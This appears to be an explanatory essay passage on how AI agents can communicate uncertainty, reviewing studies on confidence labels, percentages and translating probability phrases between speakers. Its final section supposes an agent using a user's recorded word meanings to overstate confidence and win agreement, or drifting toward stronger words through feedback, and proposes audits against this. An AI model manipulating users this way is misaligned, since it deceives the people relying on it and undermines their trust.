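People can also rely on an AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37 percent of a difficult task right on their own and 50 percent after seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, so they would probably have done better by following it more often. Explanations left their accuracy almost unchanged at 49 percent, although their confidence rose. The study was small (its statistics imply about 27 participants), but it shows why more hedging isn't always safer, since these participants needed a reason to trust the AI more.

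Showing people an AI's uncertainty can discourage them from checking what it says. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that marked uncertainty at different levels of detail. When the display marked individual tokens (words or parts of words), people agreed with the AI more often. When it marked relations, people clicked fewer links, searched the web less and said they relied more on the AI. They seem to have used the display instead of looking things up.

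### Words or percentages?

In an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly, Warren and colleagues compared several ways to express a chatbot's confidence. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a high or low confidence label, others "85%" or "30%", and others a sentence that expressed confidence or doubt, along with icons for sources. A control group saw only the answer.

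On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference didn't depend significantly on the format. It is remarkably small, but each participant saw only one screenshot, so someone shown 85 percent, for example, couldn't compare it with 30 percent. Some of the sentences expressing doubt were also hard to take seriously, such as the one about Newton's second law, which warned of possible "disagreement in the math world".

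Before people learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot slightly more when it expressed its confidence with a verbal label than with a percentage. Afterward, the format made no significant difference. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should err on the side of caution, because trust fell more after a confident wrong answer than after a hesitant right one. But that difference comes mostly from whether the answer was right. The stated confidence changed the average loss of trust by only about 0.15 points, so unnecessary hedging would preserve very little trust and make the hedges less informative.

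*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found a small effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

Percentages can also be ambiguous. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked. An agent that says "85 percent" should therefore explain what the number refers to, for example by saying "about 85 in 100 answers like this one turn out to be right".

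This experiment didn't test a word and a percentage together, the format that worked well for intelligence forecasts. It also measured people's impressions, not their decisions. Over many conversations, an agent's track record may matter more than how it expresses confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people thought it was correct, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers.

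### Translating between two people's vocabularies

If a doctor and a patient use "likely" differently, a program could translate one person's words into the other's. Budescu and Karelitz (2003), in *Inter-personal Communication of Precise and Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*, tested this with 128 students in four studies. The method has three steps:

1. Each person lists the phrases they normally use, usually between 5 and 11.
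2. They rate how well each phrase fits eleven probabilities from 0 to 100 percent, which gives a membership curve for each phrase.
3. The program replaces the speaker's phrase with the listener's phrase that has the most similar curve.

One measure of similarity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. Another is the total area between them. Using made-up peaks, a translation might look like this:

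| Doctor says | Peak of the doctor's curve | Patient reads | Peak of the patient's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| "possible" | 35% | "some chance" | 30% |
| "likely" | 60% | "good chance" | 60% |
| "very likely" | 80% | "likely" | 75% |

To test the method, Budescu and Karelitz had people describe the chance that a dart would land in the shaded part of a circle. They then checked how often two people gave the same description of the same circle. The table shows the results with the second measure of similarity, which worked about as well as the first.

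| Study | Own words | Translated words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 29% |
| 2 | 4% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 4% | 35% | 40% |
| 4, across languages | 6% | 34% | 40% |

Translation closed 56 to 86 percent of the gap between words and numbers. In the fourth study, which included speakers of French, German, Spanish, Russian and Turkish, it did much better than the participants' own translations into English.

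The figures for untranslated words make ordinary conversation look worse than it is. If one person said "good chance" and the other said "likely", the researchers counted a disagreement even if both meant 60 percent. The figures for numbers aren't a true upper limit either, because people could choose from 21 numbers but far fewer phrases, so an exact match was less likely with numbers.

An agent would more often have to turn a probability into one of the listener's phrases. For about 60 percent of the numbers that participants gave, the curves picked a phrase that the same person had used for circles they judged equally likely. But accuracy varied between people. The method was right at most 40 percent of the time for a quarter of them, and at least 75 percent for another 23 percent. An agent should therefore test its translations on each listener before relying on them.

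Budescu and Karelitz planned an automatic translator for groups of experts, but they hadn't tested whether translation improved decisions. They also warned that a translator can't settle real disagreements. An anti-smoking activist and a tobacco lobbyist who read the same study would give different probabilities even if they used the same vocabulary.

### How listeners learn what a speaker means

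People also adapt without a program. Schuster and Degen, in *I know what you're probably going to say*, showed people videos of a speaker telling a child how likely they were to get a gumball of a certain color. Viewers could see what share of the gumballs in the machine had that color. When 60 percent were blue, a "cautious" speaker said "You might get a blue one", while a "confident" speaker said "You'll probably get a blue one".

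After 20 of these videos, viewers expected the cautious speaker to describe a 60 percent chance with "might" and the confident speaker to use "probably". In a second experiment, both speakers used the two words equally often, and viewers still expected different things from them, so they weren't just learning which word a speaker preferred. In a third experiment with 80 people, viewers took both words to mean a higher probability when the cautious speaker said them.

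Schuster and Degen explain this with a model in which each word has a threshold, the probability above which the speaker is willing to use it. A speaker prefers words that narrow down the probability, but may avoid some of them out of habit. The listener starts with a guess about the thresholds and habits, then updates it with each example.

In a simplified version, a speaker has only two words. "Might" is true for any probability above 0 percent. "Probably" is true above 50 percent for a confident speaker and above 75 percent for a cautious one. The listener initially thinks the two types of speaker are equally likely.

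Suppose the listener hears "might" when the chance is 60 percent. A cautious speaker has to say "might", because "probably" would be false by their standard. A confident speaker could say either. "Probably" narrows the probability to half the scale, which makes it twice as informative as "might", so in the simplest version of the model the confident speaker says "probably" two times in three and "might" one time in three. Hearing "might" therefore makes the odds 3 to 1 that the speaker is cautious, and a second such example makes them 9 to 1.

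| Times the listener has heard "might" at 60% | Chance that the speaker is cautious | Average probability that "probably" conveys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 75% | 83% |
| 2 | 90% | 86% |
| 3 | 96% | 87% |

The listener has learned something about "probably" without hearing the speaker use it. The speaker's habits matter too, because if the listener knows that a speaker avoids saying "almost certainly", "probably" could mean anything up to 100 percent. Schuster and Degen's full model has seven sentences the speaker can choose from and a range of thresholds for each. The version that updates both thresholds and habits was by far the most likely to produce the participants' responses, although in the first of the learning experiments a version that updates only thresholds came closer to the average responses.

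Listeners can keep track of how different speakers use words of uncertainty, according to *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions*. But *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions* found that some people adapt more than others, so an agent can't assume that every user will learn how it uses these words.

The speakers in the gumball videos were people, and Budescu and Karelitz studied translation only between people. These experiments don't test whether users would learn an AI agent's habits in much the same way, though it seems likely. Gumballs also make learning unusually easy, because the listener can see the true probability. A passenger who hears "the bridge is probably open" can at most find out whether it was open, and would need many such cases to work out what the agent means by "probably".

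### What an agent would need

An agent that adapts its wording needs a default meaning of each phrase for new users, a way to ask users what they mean, and a record of their answers. The default can be the average meaning, with a range printed beside the phrase, as in the official scales.

Asking for full membership curves takes too long. With seven phrases and eleven ratings each, a passenger would make 77 judgments before the trip. The agent could instead ask for the lowest, best and highest probability for the two or three phrases it uses most. Or it could ask only when the answer matters: "When you say the bridge is likely closed, do you mean six chances in ten, or nine?"

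One answer isn't enough to replace the default, because a person doesn't always give the same number for a word. Suppose people's meanings for "likely" average 75 percent with a standard deviation of 13 points, and one person's answers vary by about 8 points between occasions. If a new passenger says 60, that answer should get a weight of 13² / (13² + 8²), or about 0.73, and the default of 75 should get the rest. The agent's estimate is then about 64 percent. If the passenger says 60 again, the estimate falls to about 62.

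The record should have separate entries for what a person means by a word and what they understand when they hear it, since people are less consistent when they choose words than when they interpret them. It should also note the topic. The agent shouldn't infer meanings from behavior alone. A passenger who turns around on hearing that a closure is "possible" may think the chance is high, or may think it is low but have a flight to catch.

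Two-way adaptation can also go wrong if both sides change at once. Suppose an agent says "probably" for a 60 percent chance, and its passenger gradually learns this. Meanwhile, the agent looks up the passenger's old answer, that "probably" means 75 percent, and starts using the word only for 75 percent chances. The passenger now takes "probably" to mean 60 percent when the agent means 75. The agent would be safer keeping its usage fixed or telling the user when it changes. A developer who replaces the underlying language model can cause the same problem without noticing.

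There may be no word that suits everyone in a group. If the agent words the same probability differently for each member, they may argue about whether it said "likely" or "a good chance". A message to a group should therefore include the number.

A record of how someone responds to words could also help an agent manipulate that person. An agent might be 65 percent confident in a claim and know that a user takes "likely" to mean 65 percent and "very likely" to mean 85 percent. It could then say "very likely" whenever it wants the user to agree. Even if nobody intends this, a system that learns from whether users accept its advice may come to favor stronger words because users accept its advice more often when it uses them. Schuster and Degen's model leaves out the motive to persuade, because it assumes that speakers want only to be informative and to use the words they prefer.

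A designer can reduce this risk by having the agent settle on a probability before it chooses its words, and by storing both the probability and the wording. An auditor could then check whether the wording conveys that probability to that user, and whether the agent uses stronger words when it has something to gain. The auditor should also check the length of explanations, since extra length can raise people's confidence even when the hedge is accurate.
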